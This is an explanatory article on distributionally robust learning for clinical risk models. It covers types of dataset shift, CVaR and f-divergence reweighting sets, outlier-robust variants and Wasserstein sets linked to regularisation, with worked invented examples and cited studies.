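# Distributionally robust learning against declared shifts, and its limits in clinical prediction

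## Why can a clinical prediction model fail in a new setting, and what does robust training promise?

Distributionally robust learning trains prediction models for data that may differ from the data the developer has. The developer declares a set of possible differences, then trains a model to minimize its error under the worst difference in that set. This is useful in medicine because hospitals differ in their patients, equipment and practices, and each hospital changes over time, so a model that predicts well on one hospital's records may predict badly at another hospital or in later years.

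### Risk models and the assumption behind them

A risk model uses a patient's hospital records, such as age, diagnoses and laboratory results, to estimate the probability of an outcome, for example death within 30 days. Developers fit it to the records of past patients whose outcomes they know. Here $X$ denotes the recorded inputs, $Y$ the outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if not) and $f(X)$ the predicted probability.

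To fit the model, developers need a loss function $L$, which measures how far a prediction lies from the truth. A common choice is the squared difference, $(Y - f(X))^2$. If a model gives a patient a 20% risk of death and the patient dies, the loss is 0.64; if the patient lives, it is 0.04. What developers would like to make small is the expected loss over all the patients the model will ever meet. Nobody can compute that, as Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021), in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, explain, because it would require having seen every possible patient. Developers therefore minimise the average loss over the $n$ patients in the training data:

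$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(y_i, f(x_i)).$$

This is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the ordinary way to train a model. It relies on future patients coming from the same population as the training patients, so that both groups follow the same joint distribution $P(X, Y)$. A difference between the two groups' distributions is called a distribution shift, or dataset shift in many papers.

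The usual check does not test this assumption. Developers train the model on a random part of their records and measure its error on the rest. Both parts come from the same hospital and years, so a good result is evidence about that hospital in those years. Data from elsewhere make a better test, though Dockès and colleagues warn that independent studies often share the same recruitment bias. If very sick patients are hard to recruit, every study will have too few of them.

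Besides the loss, clinical papers mostly report two other measures, the AUC and calibration. The AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it; 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed outcome rates. Among patients to whom a well-calibrated model gives a 20% risk, about one in five has the outcome. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If every risk predicted by a well-calibrated model is halved, the AUC doesn't change, but the predictions are now half the observed rates. Conversely, if 5% of patients have an outcome and a model gives every patient a 5% risk, its predictions match the overall rate and its expected squared loss is only 0.0475. But its AUC is 0.5, so it is useless for deciding whom to treat first.

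A model's AUC can fall substantially even when the model itself hasn't changed. *AI Gone Astray* (2022), a technical supplement to an investigation by the news outlet STAT, describes models that replicate commercial approaches to predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In the most notable case, a neural network's AUC fell from 0.729 to 0.525 over a decade.

### Two failures

In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues discussed a model that predicted death among hospital patients with pneumonia. The aim was to treat high-risk patients aggressively and send low-risk patients home. According to *Reliable Decision Support using Counterfactual Models* (Schulam and Saria, 2017), the model predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma than for other patients. The researchers traced this to hospital policy: asthmatic patients with pneumonia went straight to intensive care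 and received more aggressive treatment. If doctors had used the model to decide who could go home, asthmatic patients might have received less care than before because of survival rates that the extra care had produced.

The arithmetic is simple, and it shows why more data from the same hospital would not have helped. Let $M$ be death, $A$ asthma and $I$ intensive care. Among pneumonia patients,

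$$P(M \mid A) = \sum_{i} P(M \mid A, I = i)\, P(I = i \mid A).$$

The last factor is admission policy. Suppose (the figures are invented) that 5% of asthmatic patients die when they get intensive care and 20% when they do not, while 11% of the other pneumonia patients die. If the hospital sends 90% of asthmatic patients to intensive care, 6.5% of them die, so asthma predicts lower risk in its records. If it sends only 10%, 18.5% die, and asthma predicts higher risk. *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions and the Tradeoff Between Stability and Performance* (Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria, 2019) points out that this problem arises when intensive care is missing from the model's inputs. If it were recorded, a model that predicts death from both asthma and intensive care would stay valid under a new admission policy.

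The other failure involved a model that used laboratory data to predict an adverse event, which Subbaswamy (2020) describes in a set of lecture slides, *Proactively Addressing Failures to Engineer Reliable Machine Learning Systems*. The model was trained on records from 2011 to 2013. It did very well on data from 2014 but deteriorated sharply on data from 2015. Subbaswamy attributes this to the model's dependence on how clinicians ordered tests, which had changed. The slides give no figures and credit the case to a paper by Schulam and Saria that does not contain it, so the case is better treated as an illustration than as a measured result. Still, the model failed even though it had passed a test on data from a later year, which most people would consider a strict check.

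Doctors order tests when they are worried, so how often they order them can predict the outcome well, and a model can rely on it. Subbaswamy and Saria (2020), in *I-SPEC*, tested what happens when such a pattern changes between hospitals. They added an artificial variable, the time of day of laboratory measurements, to the records of 24,787 intensive-care patients from three hospitals in one network. They tied morning measurements to death at the first hospital and night measurements to death at the third, with no link at the second. A model trained on all the variables at the first hospital had a median AUC of 0.88 there, 0.86 at the second and 0.80 at the third. The drop shows how a model can fail when a pattern changes, but because the reversal was artificial, it is little evidence of how often real hospitals differ this much.

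### Three kinds of shift

Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of the inputs, $P(X)$, while the distribution of the outcome given the inputs, $P(Y \mid X)$, stays the same. Dockès and colleagues give the example of a model that estimates tumour volume from a CT image. If the people who assemble the training data discard noisy images, the hospital will later give the model images of a kind that was rare in training. But a given image still implies the same tumour volume, so what the model has learned remains valid, at least where it had enough training examples.

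With concept shift, $P(Y \mid X)$ itself changes, so the same inputs correspond to a different risk. In the CT example, suppose patients who received a low dose of contrast agent (the dye that makes tissue show up) are rare in the training data. In the toy model of Dockès and colleagues, the image reading is the tumour volume plus the contrast dose plus noise. Noise aside, a reading of 10 means a volume of 6 when the dose is 4 and a volume of 8 when the dose is 2. A model fitted to high-dose patients will underestimate the tumours of low-dose patients, however many high-dose patients it was trained on.

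In subpopulation shift, the proportions of groups change but the distribution of data within each group stays the same. For example, a hospital that opens a geriatric ward gets more patients over 75, but patients in that age group are no different from before. If the model was already less accurate for them, its average error rises. Dockès and colleagues cite work on chest X-rays in which diagnosis was unreliable for one sex when the training data over-represented the other.

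The kind of shift a hospital faces depends partly on what it records. In the pneumonia case, the change of admission policy is a concept shift for a model that takes only asthma as an input, because asthma now implies a different risk. For a model that also takes intensive care as an input, it is a covariate shift, because one combination of inputs has become rarer while the risk for each combination is unchanged. So when a developer promises protection against "covariate shift", the clinical meaning of that promise depends on the model's inputs.

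### Reactive and proactive methods

Reactive methods use data from the new setting. The standard one is importance weighting, which needs the new patients' inputs but not their outcomes. Developers weight each training patient by the density ratio, which is how many times more common that kind of patient is in the new population than in the training population, and then train as usual. Dockès and colleagues tried this on UK Biobank, a large British research cohort, where they predicted whether people smoked and made the age distribution differ between the training and test data. Weighting helped a simple linear model but harmed a more flexible one. In their view, the flexible model had already captured the relation at all ages, so the weights only added noise. Weighting also cannot make up for kinds of patients who are absent from the training data, such as women when the dataset contains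 only men. Inputs without outcomes cannot reveal a concept shift, because the change is in the outcomes.

The larger difficulty is that data from the new setting may not exist. In *Tutorial*, an overview of safe and reliable machine learning, Saria and Subbaswamy (2019) observe that developers may not know where a model will run, or that the setting may lie in the future. Deploying the model can also change how doctors practise. Proactive methods therefore rely on an assumption about what might change instead of data from the new setting.

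Some proactive methods infer that assumption from several training hospitals, by looking for relations that hold in all of them. Subbaswamy and Saria object that the developer then does not know which shifts the model is safe against. If the training hospitals used different X-ray machines but the same imaging protocol, a relation that holds in all of them may also hold with new machines but fail under a new protocol, and the developer will have no warning. They propose declaring the shifts explicitly instead. A developer can do that by naming the processes that may change by any amount, usually with a selection diagram (a causal graph with those processes marked), or by limiting how much the data may change.

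Robust training protects a model only to the extent that the declared shifts match the real ones. Schulam and Saria trained two versions of an ordinary model on simulated patients, each under a different treatment policy, and tested both on the same patients. The AUC was 0.853 under one policy and 0.832 under the other, and an individual's risk score, on a scale from 0 to 1, differed between versions by 0.083 on average. Their own model, which predicts what would happen if doctors gave no further treatment, had an AUC of 0.872 under both policies. It relies on the assumption that treatment decisions depended only on recorded information. When they simulated a third policy that broke this assumption, its AUC dropped to 0.829. They add that data alone cannot, in general, test such assumptions.

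### The robust objective and its guarantee

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) writes the declaration into the training problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{Q \in \mathcal{U}}\; \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim Q}\big[L(Y, f_\theta(X))\big].$$

Here $\theta$ is the set of adjustable numbers inside the model, and $f_\theta$ is the model they produce. $Q$ is one possible distribution of patients and outcomes, and the uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$ contains every distribution the developer wants protection against. $\mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim Q}[\cdot]$ is the average over patients from $Q$, and $L$ is the loss from before. The inner maximum is the model's worst-case risk, which is its expected loss on the distribution in $\mathcal{U}$ where it does worst. The outer minimum picks the model with the smallest worst-case risk. If $\mathcal{U}$ contains only the training data's distribution, the problem is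 ERM again.

Every guarantee in this field has the same form. Let $Q_{\text{new}}$ be the distribution the model meets in use and $B$ the bound that the developer states, which must be at least the worst-case risk. Then

$$Q_{\text{new}} \in \mathcal{U} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mathbb{E}_{Q_{\text{new}}}\big[L(Y, f_\theta(X))\big] \;\le\; B.$$

The guarantee holds because no member of a set can exceed the maximum over the set. In practice, developers know the training distribution only through a finite sample, so $B$ must allow for sampling error, and the guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty. The proof doesn't depend on how the developer trained the model, so an ERM model has the same guarantee at its own value of $B$, which is usually larger because robust training works to lower the worst-case risk.

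An invented example shows what robust training promises and the limits of that promise. A hospital has two candidate models, and 20% of its patients are 75 or over. The developer expects that share to be anywhere between 20% and 50% in future, and so defines the uncertainty set as all mixtures of the older and younger patients within that range.

| | Loss, under 75 | Loss, 75 and over | Expected loss at 20% | Expected loss at 50% |
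|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.140 | 0.200 |
| Model B | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.152 | 0.170 |

ERM picks model A, which is better on today's patients. DRO picks model B, whose worst-case expected loss is 0.17, compared with 0.20 for model A. The hospital is therefore guaranteed an expected loss of at most 0.17 for any share of older patients in the declared range. If the share rises to 70%, model B's expected loss is 0.182, slightly above the bound. If the share instead stays at 50% but a new treatment changes which older patients die, raising the loss among them from 0.20 to 0.35, the expected loss is 0.245. The age mix is still inside the declared range, so a hospital that monitored only the age mix would not detect the problem.

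The bound also applies only to the average loss. It does not guarantee a minimum AUC, as the model that gives everybody a 5% risk shows, or good calibration in any particular group.

Adding distributions to the declared set can raise the maximum error but never lower it. If the set held every conceivable distribution, the worst case would be a population made up entirely of copies of the patient for whom the model errs most. Many methods therefore fix a radius, which limits how far a distribution in the set may lie from the training distribution. Protection against the worst case can also worsen performance under ordinary conditions. Subbaswamy and colleagues find that models that ignore the unstable relations do better in the worst environment, while models that use them can do better on average. In simulations by Subbaswamy and Saria, the unprotected model had the lower error under small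 shifts, but its error quickly became much the larger as the shift grew.

The idea dates from the 1940s, when the statistician Abraham Wald proposed choosing the decision whose worst result is least bad (maximin when one counts gains, minimax when one counts losses). Herbert Scarf applied the rule to an unknown distribution in 1958, when he worked out how much stock a shop should order if it knows only the mean and variance of demand. In robust optimisation, which grew quickly in the 1990s, engineers and planners looked for solutions that stay acceptable for every value of the uncertain quantities within a stated range. DRO replaces that range of values with a set of probability distributions. When machine-learning researchers took it up, much of their disagreement was over how to define that set.

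## What is protected when training allows any reweighting of the patients in the data?

A developer who cannot say how the next hospital will differ can still protect a model against changes in the mix of patients. The sets in this section keep every patient's record as it is and vary only how much each patient counts. If the share of patients with kidney failure doubles, for example, each of them counts twice and everyone else counts a little less. This weight is the density ratio. With $w$ for the weight and $\ell$ for the model's loss on a patient, the expected loss in the shifted population $Q$ is a weighted average over the training population $P$:

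$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]=\mathbb{E}_P[w\,\ell],\qquad w\ge 0,\quad \mathbb{E}_P[w]=1.$$

Methods differ mainly in how they limit the weights.

### A cap on the weights

The most direct limit is a cap on how much more common any kind of patient may become, such as five times. In an invented example with ten patients, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. Eight patients have a loss of 0.1, one has 1.0 and one has 2.0, which is the loss when a patient dies after the model predicted a 13.5% risk of death. The average loss is 0.38. Each patient starts as 10% of the population, so under a cap of five each can grow to at most 50%. The population with the highest average loss is therefore split evenly between the patients with losses of 1.0 and 2.0, and its average loss is 1.5. This is the average over the 20% of patients with the highest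 losses, or the conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level $\alpha = 0.8$.

In general, a cap of $1/(1-\alpha)$ gives the average loss over the worst-off fraction $1-\alpha$. (Many machine-learning papers write $\alpha$ for the fraction itself.) There is a formula for it that does not require searching over weights:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\min_{\eta}\Big\{\eta+\frac{\mathbb{E}_P[(\ell-\eta)_+]}{1-\alpha}\Big\},$$

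where $(\ell-\eta)_+$ is the amount by which a loss exceeds $\eta$, or zero if it does not. To see why this holds, take any number $\eta$ and any permitted weights. Because the weights average 1,

$$\mathbb{E}_P[w\ell]=\eta+\mathbb{E}_P[w(\ell-\eta)]\le \eta+\frac{\mathbb{E}_P[(\ell-\eta)_+]}{1-\alpha}.$$

Setting the negative differences to zero and raising every weight to the cap can only increase the average, so every $\eta$ gives an upper bound on the worst case. The bound is exact when $\eta$ separates the worst-off fraction from everyone else, because the worst-case weights then equal the cap for patients above $\eta$ and zero for those below it. For the ten patients, $\eta = 1$ gives $1 + 0.1/0.2 = 1.5$. Poor choices give looser bounds, such as 1.9 for $\eta = 0$ and 2.0 for $\eta = 2$.

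The cap is easier to choose than most radii because it corresponds to the size of the smallest patient group it fully covers. A group that makes up a fifth of the training patients becomes the whole population when each member counts five times and nobody else counts. So a cap of five covers every group of at least that size, as Duchi and Namkoong (2018) point out in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*. This holds even if nobody knows who is in the group or has recorded what its members have in common.

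### A limit on the average departure

A cap permits a weight of 4.9 at no cost and forbids 5.1. An f-divergence instead puts a price on each weight and limits the average price:

$$D_f(Q\,\|\,P)=\mathbb{E}_P[f(w)]\le\rho.$$

Here $\rho$ is the radius and $f$ is a convex function that is zero at $w=1$, so the divergence is zero when the population is not reweighted. Two common choices are the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, with $f(w)=w\ln w-w+1$, and the chi-square divergence, with $f(w)=\tfrac12(w-1)^2$. Some papers omit the ½, so the same radius can allow different amounts of reweighting in different papers.

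With the chi-square divergence the worst case has a simple form, as long as the radius is small enough that no weight has to go below zero:

$$\max_Q\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]=\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]+\sqrt{2\rho\,\mathrm{Var}_P(\ell)}.$$

The losses of the ten patients have a standard deviation of 0.603. At a radius of 0.5, the worst-case risk is therefore 0.98, and the patient with loss 2.0 makes up 37% of the worst population. At a radius of 2, the risk rises to 1.59 and that patient's share to 64%. A chi-square set of radius 2 contains every population that a cap of five allows, because if no weight exceeds 5 and the weights average 1, their squares average at most 5, which makes the divergence at most 2. The set also contains some populations that the cap excludes, such as the one in which a single patient makes up 64%, so its worst-case risk is slightly above the 1.5 reached under the cap.

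Under the KL divergence, the worst-case weights grow exponentially with the loss. Duchi and Namkoong note that the worst case can then be infinite unless very large losses are sufficiently rare. They consider how to choose $f$ and $\rho$ an open question.

### Training, and how many patients it takes

In each round of robust training, the computer calculates every training patient's loss under the current model, finds the permitted weights that make the weighted average loss largest, and adjusts the model to reduce that weighted average. It then repeats these steps, because the adjustment changes the losses and other patients may now have the largest ones. In the example with a cap of five, the first adjustment would depend only on the two patients with the largest losses. If the loss is convex in the model's adjustable numbers, as in logistic regression, the whole problem is convex and any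 local minimum is also a global one, but this is not guaranteed for a neural network.

The computer can only reweight a sample, whereas the promise concerns the population. Duchi and Namkoong bound the gap between the two. They assume that the patients are independent draws from $P$ and that every loss lies between 0 and some number $M$. For the chi-square divergence, a fixed model and at least three patients, the worst-case risk in the sample, $\hat R_\rho$, and in the population, $R_\rho$, then satisfy

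$$|\hat R_\rho-R_\rho|\le\frac{10\,s^2M}{\sqrt n}\max\Big(\frac{s}{s-1},\,2\Big)\Big(\tfrac12+\sqrt{t+2\ln n}\Big),\qquad s=\sqrt{1+2\rho},$$

with probability at least $1-2e^{-t}$. A similar bound holds for the trained model, whose worst-case risk comes close to the lowest that any model of its type could achieve. That bound is looser for more flexible models.

Apart from the logarithm, the error shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, so halving it takes four times as many patients. Larger sets of reweightings can require more. If $f(w)$ grows like $w^{1.5}$ instead of $w^2$, the rate drops to $n^{-1/3}$ and halving the error takes eight times as many patients. A slowly growing $f$ lets rare patients gain a great deal of weight, so the sample must contain enough of them to measure how well the model performs on them. Duchi and Namkoong prove that no other method can improve on these rates by more than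 logarithmic factors. Their theorem does not cover KL sets or CVaR.

The constants are too large for the bound to serve as a certificate. With 10,000 patients, losses between 0 and 1, a radius of 2 and a confidence of 90%, the right-hand side is about 5.1, although the risk cannot exceed 1. Reducing the bound to 0.1 would require about 45 million patients. The theorem is better read as describing how the error shrinks as the number of patients grows. For actual numbers, the paper derives large-sample confidence intervals, which need extra smoothness conditions.

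### Two meanings of the radius

Some papers on distributionally robust training use the same objective to account for sampling error, not shift. They let the radius shrink in proportion to $1/n$, so the set covers the populations that could plausibly have produced the sample, and the worst case is an upper confidence limit on the ordinary expected loss at the same hospital. A fixed radius covers populations that really differ from the one sampled, so the protection does not shrink as the developer collects more data.

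Under the chi-square formula, a radius of $2/n$ gives a worst case of 0.76 for the ten patients and 0.42 for a thousand patients with the same mix of losses, close to the plain average of 0.38. A fixed radius of 2 gives 1.59 for both samples. A developer who wants protection at another hospital should therefore check whether a method's radius shrinks as the sample grows or stays fixed before relying on the word "robust".

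The training data alone do not determine what radius to use. Duchi and Namkoong suggest two heuristics for choosing it. The first is to sort the training cases by outcome into five equal groups, hold out part of each, and pick the radius and divergence that perform best on the worst held-out group. The second is to use a small extra dataset from a group known to fare worse than average. In a simulation with 1,000 training cases, 100 such extra cases were enough to choose a setting that did well on an even rarer group. Neither heuristic extends the guarantee beyond the chosen radius.

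### Reweighting on the inputs only

So far the weights could depend on the outcome as well as the inputs, which makes the worst case harsher. Suppose nine of the ten patients have identical inputs, and the model gives each a 13.5% risk of death. Eight live, with a loss of 0.1 each, and one dies, with a loss of 2.0. The tenth patient has different inputs and a loss of 1.0. In the worst population under a cap of five, the eight survivors get zero weight, so everyone with those inputs dies. No hospital could have this population if mortality for given inputs stays the same.

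Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, therefore let the weights depend on the inputs alone. All nine patients must then have the same weight, and what counts is their average loss, 0.31. The tenth patient can still grow to 50% of the population, so the worst case is $0.5\times1.0+0.5\times0.31=0.66$, compared with 1.5 before. In the CVaR formula, the expected loss for given inputs takes the place of the individual loss:

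$$\min_\eta\Big\{\eta+\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_P\big[(\mathbb{E}[\ell\mid X]-\eta)_+\big]\Big\}.$$

Their toy example shows that pessimism can also make training focus on the wrong people. A straight line through the origin is fitted to a majority of 85% with noisy outcomes and a minority of 15% whose outcomes have no noise and follow the opposite trend. Ordinary training fits the majority but not the minority. Training against all reweightings mostly gives more weight to majority cases with large errors caused by noise, which no model could have predicted. Training against reweightings that depend only on the inputs gives more weight to the minority instead.

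Patients rarely have identical inputs, so nobody can observe the expected loss for given inputs. Duchi and colleagues assume that this loss changes smoothly with the inputs, and in effect average each patient's loss with those of similar patients. With ten inputs, the guaranteed error shrinks at best as $n^{-1/11}$, where $n$ is the number of patients, and at that rate halving it would take about 2,000 times as many patients. The method did much better in simulations. With 50 inputs and more than 1,000 cases, it had a lower loss on the worst 5% of the population than both ordinary training and training against all reweightings. They also report good results on word similarity, wine quality and reoffending, none of which is a clinical task.

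A lower worst case helps only if the set still contains the shift that happens. In the pneumonia example, the change of admission policy raises asthmatic patients' mortality from 6.5% to 18.5%, so if asthma is the model's only input, their deaths become 2.8 times as common. The set of all reweightings with a cap of five includes this shift, but a set that reweights on the inputs alone does not, at any radius, because this is a concept shift. Duchi and colleagues acknowledge the problem of unrecorded causes and offer an intermediate version, in which the developer declares how much such causes could change the expected loss for given inputs. When the declared amount is zero, this is the input-only set, and as the amount grows, it approaches the set of all reweightings. Developers can also narrow the input-only set by allowing only some inputs to shift, such as geographic location.

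Reweighting on the inputs also helps only when a model is too simple to gain accuracy for some patients without losing it for others. If a model can learn the true risk for every kind of patient, those predictions minimise the expected loss for each kind, so they are best for any mix of patients. This fits the UK Biobank experiment, where only the simpler model improved with weighting.

### Patients the data do not contain

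Like importance weighting, robust training cannot make up for patients who are missing from the data, because they have zero weight in every population in the set, whatever the radius. A hospital with only three dialysis patients is hardly better off than one with none. The worst-case population can give those three much more weight, but the extra weight adds no information about how other dialysis patients differ from them.

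Duchi and Namkoong illustrate this with a classifier trained on images of handwritten digits, between 0 and 10% of which were replaced with typewritten ones, and tested on typewritten digits. When typewritten digits made up 10% of the training data, robust training cut the error on them from 2.1% to 0.6%. When there were none, the error hardly changed (17.4% with ordinary training and 16.8% with robust training), and the error on the digit 6 rose from 35.6% to 38.4%. Robust training helped much only when the training data included the minority, so it was no substitute for collecting that data.

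### When the robust classifier is the ordinary one

Many hospitals use a model only to sort patients into high and low risk. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, proved that robust training over an f-divergence set may then achieve nothing beyond ordinary training. For example, suppose that reweighting can increase a patient's weight at most fivefold, and that the loss is 1 for a patient sorted wrongly and 0 otherwise. The worst population then contains five times as many mistakes, so a model that is wrong for 6% of patients has a worst-case error of 30%, and one that is wrong for 8% has 40%. The model with the lower ordinary error also has the lower worst-case error, until both worst-case errors reach 100%. Choosing the most robust model therefore means choosing the most accurate one.

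In practice, developers train on a smooth loss, such as the logarithmic loss, because the number of mistakes is hard to minimise directly. Hu and colleagues show that even with such a loss, robust training over these sets still leads to the classifications that are best for the training population, given unlimited data and a fully flexible model. They also show that with a finite sample and an ordinary model, any solution robust training reaches is also a solution of ordinary training with a steeper loss, which penalises large errors more heavily. The main effect is to make the model more sensitive to outliers.

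This objection is serious, but it concerns models that sort patients into classes and are judged by how many they get wrong. A clinical model that reports a 7% or a 30% risk to users who care about the number is closer to the regression case, where Hu and colleagues accept that a steeper loss may bring real robustness. Duchi and colleagues also reply that letting the weights depend only on the inputs reduces the problem, because training can then no longer give extra weight to individual mistakes.

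Hu and colleagues address this by restricting the weights further. The developer sorts the training data into categories, for instance by outcome or by the time and place of collection, and all cases in a category must have the same weight. The developer thus specifies which groups' proportions may change. For the chi-square divergence and a small radius, the worst-case risk is the ordinary risk plus a multiple of the spread in risk between categories, so a model scores well only if it does about equally well in all of them.

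The experiments used linear models on eight standard datasets, and the declared shift was a change in how common each outcome is. On the "adult" dataset, ordinary training had an error of 15.3% and a worst-case error of 30.4%. Robust training without categories was no better, at 15.4% and 30.4%. Robust training with categories lowered the worst-case error to 19.1% but raised the ordinary error to 18.7%. On "satimage", it raised the ordinary error from 25.2% to 32.2% and left the worst-case error unchanged.

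### Outliers and wrong labels

Robust training gives most weight to the patients with the largest losses, and some of those losses are large because the record is wrong. If a clerk records a healthy patient who went home as dead, a good model will have a large loss on that patient, and robust training will push the model to fit the mistake.

*DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated the effect on a dataset of 5,049 defendants, where the task was to predict reoffending. Robust training, with either CVaR or the chi-square divergence, was less accurate than ordinary training, both on average and for the worst-off demographic group, and its accuracy fluctuated sharply during training. It became accurate and stable after the researchers removed the 1,000 cases that ordinary models fitted worst, in five rounds of 200. This improvement is limited evidence, because the removed cases were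 simply the hardest to fit and some were probably correct. A second test is more convincing. Flipping 20% of the labels in the cleaned data harmed ordinary training only slightly but robust training badly.

Their repair, DORO, drops a fixed fraction of the cases with the largest losses at every training step and applies the robust objective to the rest. Among the ten patients, dropping 10% removes the one with a loss of 2.0. The worst 20% of the remaining nine then have an average loss of 0.6, down from 1.5. The lower figure is more accurate if the dropped record was a clerical error. But if the record belonged to a patient with a rare disease that the model handles badly, DORO has discarded someone robust training was supposed to protect. Filtering by loss alone cannot distinguish these cases, and the developer has to guess what fraction of the records is wrong.

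Zhai and colleagues report that DORO made robust training more accurate and more stable on three datasets (defendants, faces and online comments). According to *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025), DORO has no proof of convergence, and its filter can fail even at estimating an average from contaminated data. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) adds a similar filter to a smoother robust objective and analyses its convergence. A hospital may do better to start by checking the records with the largest losses by hand, since a clinician can often see which are mistakes.

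### Rules for choosing a treatment

The same sets can protect a rule that decides whom to treat. This is harder than predicting risk, because the records show what happened to each patient under one treatment and never under the alternative. Mandal (2026), in *Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data*, studies rules $\pi$ that map a patient's inputs to 1 (treat) or 0 (do not treat), and scores each rule by its worst-case advantage:

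$$\min_{Q:\,D_f(Q\|P)\le\rho}\ \mathbb{E}_{X\sim Q}\big[(2\pi(X)-1)\,\tau(X)\big].$$

Here $\tau(X)$ is the average effect of treatment on patients with inputs $X$, so a rule gains when it treats patients who would benefit and does not treat those whom treatment would harm. Only the mix of inputs may shift, while $\tau(X)$ must stay the same.

To estimate the effects, Mandal combines two models, one that predicts outcomes with and without treatment and one that predicts which patients doctors treated. The errors of the two models multiply, so if each shrinks like $n^{-1/4}$, their joint contribution shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$. Mandal then bounds the regret, which is the gap in worst-case advantage between the rule that the method learns and the best rule of the permitted type. Apart from logarithmic factors, the regret is at most of the order of

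$$n^{-(\beta+\gamma)}+\sqrt{d/n},$$

where $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are the rates of the two models and $d$ is the number of adjustable numbers in the rule. The bound holds for KL, chi-square and CVaR sets. It requires bounded outcomes, models that remain accurate throughout the uncertainty set, and records in which every kind of patient had some chance of receiving treatment and some chance of going without. The last condition often fails in medicine, where certain patients always receive a drug. The records must also contain whatever led doctors to treat some patients and not others.

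Mandal credits earlier researchers with similar rates and presents a faster one as the new result. If few patients have a treatment effect close to zero, the $\sqrt{d/n}$ term can shrink at a rate between $n^{-1/2}$ and $n^{-1}$, depending on how few there are. This applies to KL and chi-square sets but not to CVaR. It also assumes that the permitted rules include the ideal one, which treats exactly those who benefit. That assumption removes much of the reason for robust training, because the ideal rule is best for every mix of patients and ordinary training aims at it too. Robustness matters most for simple rules that must treat some patients wrongly, such as a single age threshold, and only the slower rate applies to them. Mandal's experiments used synthetic data and data modelled on a Californian welfare-to-work programme, with different counties for training and testing, but no patient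 data. The robust rules did better than ordinary ones under the shift and about as well without it.

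## What is protected when training allows patients' recorded values to change?

Suppose the next hospital's analyser reads lactate 0.2 mmol/L lower for every patient. (Lactate is an acid that builds up in the blood when tissues get too little oxygen.) Reweighting the old hospital's records cannot reproduce this shift, because it leaves every recorded value unchanged. A Wasserstein set can include the shift because it allows the values themselves to change. The developer assigns a penalty to each change in a patient's recorded values, and the set contains every population that the training patients could turn into while the average penalty stays within a limit.

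### The cost of changing a record

Let $c(z,z')$ be the cost of changing the record $z'$ into $z$, where a record holds the inputs and the outcome. A plan $\pi$ pairs the patients in a shifted population $Q$ with those in the training population $P$. The Wasserstein distance is the average cost of the cheapest plan:

$$W_c(Q,P)=\min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(Z,Z')\sim\pi}\big[c(Z,Z')\big].$$

The uncertainty set contains every distribution $Q$ whose distance from the training data is at most the radius $\varepsilon$. Suppose there are ten patients, distance is measured by the average change in lactate per patient, and the radius is 0.2 mmol/L. The readings can then change by at most 2 mmol/L in total. Lowering every reading by 0.2 reaches this limit, and so does changing one patient's reading by 2. Both changes produce populations that include patients the developer has never seen.

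The new analyser causes a concept shift because a patient whose lactate now reads 2.0 would have read 2.2 before, and so has a higher risk than a patient who read 2.0 on the old analyser. A set of shifts built by reweighting the inputs alone excludes all concept shifts, but the Wasserstein set includes this one.

A Wasserstein set with a small radius, however, excludes large changes in the mix of patients. Suppose that 20% of patients have a lactate of 6 and the rest have 1. A cap of five on the weights lets the sicker group grow to the whole population. A Wasserstein radius of 0.2 limits the average change in lactate to 0.2 per patient. Each extra patient with a lactate of 6 requires a change of 5, so the group can grow only from 20% to 24%. Developers therefore need different sets depending on whether they expect the mix of patients or the measurements to change.

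*Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2015) gives another reason to prefer Wasserstein sets. If the recorded values are continuous, a Kullback–Leibler set around a sample never contains the population that produced the sample, because every distribution in the set puts positive probability on the exact values sampled. Duchi and Namkoong's guarantee still holds, because it compares worst-case risks and does not require the sample's set to contain the population.

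### The link to regularisation

For logistic regression the worst case has a simple formula. Write $y=1$ for death and $y=-1$ for survival, so that the loss is $\ln(1+e^{-y(b+\beta\cdot x)})$, where $b$ is a constant and each coefficient in $\beta$ is the change in log-odds per unit of an input. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Distributionally Robust Logistic Regression*, proved that if outcomes cannot change and inputs can take any value, then

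$$\max_{Q:\,W_c(Q,\hat P)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell_i+\varepsilon\,\|\beta\|_*.$$

With one input, $\|\beta\|_*$ is the absolute value of the coefficient. If the coefficient is 0.5 per mmol/L of lactate and the radius is 0.2, the worst case adds $0.2\times0.5=0.1$ to the average loss, whatever the data.

The loss never changes faster than the log-odds do. Changing a patient's lactate by $d$ therefore raises that patient's loss by at most $0.5d$, and an average change of 0.2 raises the average loss by at most 0.1. How close the increase comes to this limit depends on how the change is distributed across patients. If the model gives every patient a 50% risk and every lactate moves by 0.2 in the harmful direction, the average loss rises by only 0.051. If the whole change is instead concentrated in one of 1,000 patients, who died, the average loss rises by 0.099,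 but that patient's lactate becomes about −200. The exact worst case therefore depends on impossible values. For possible values, the formula still gives an upper bound, but it may be loose. Restricting the inputs to possible values would tighten the bound but make it much harder to compute.

With several inputs, $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the dual of the norm that measures the changes. If that norm is the sum of the absolute changes, the penalty is the largest absolute coefficient. If it is the largest absolute change, the penalty is the sum of the absolute coefficients, as in the lasso.

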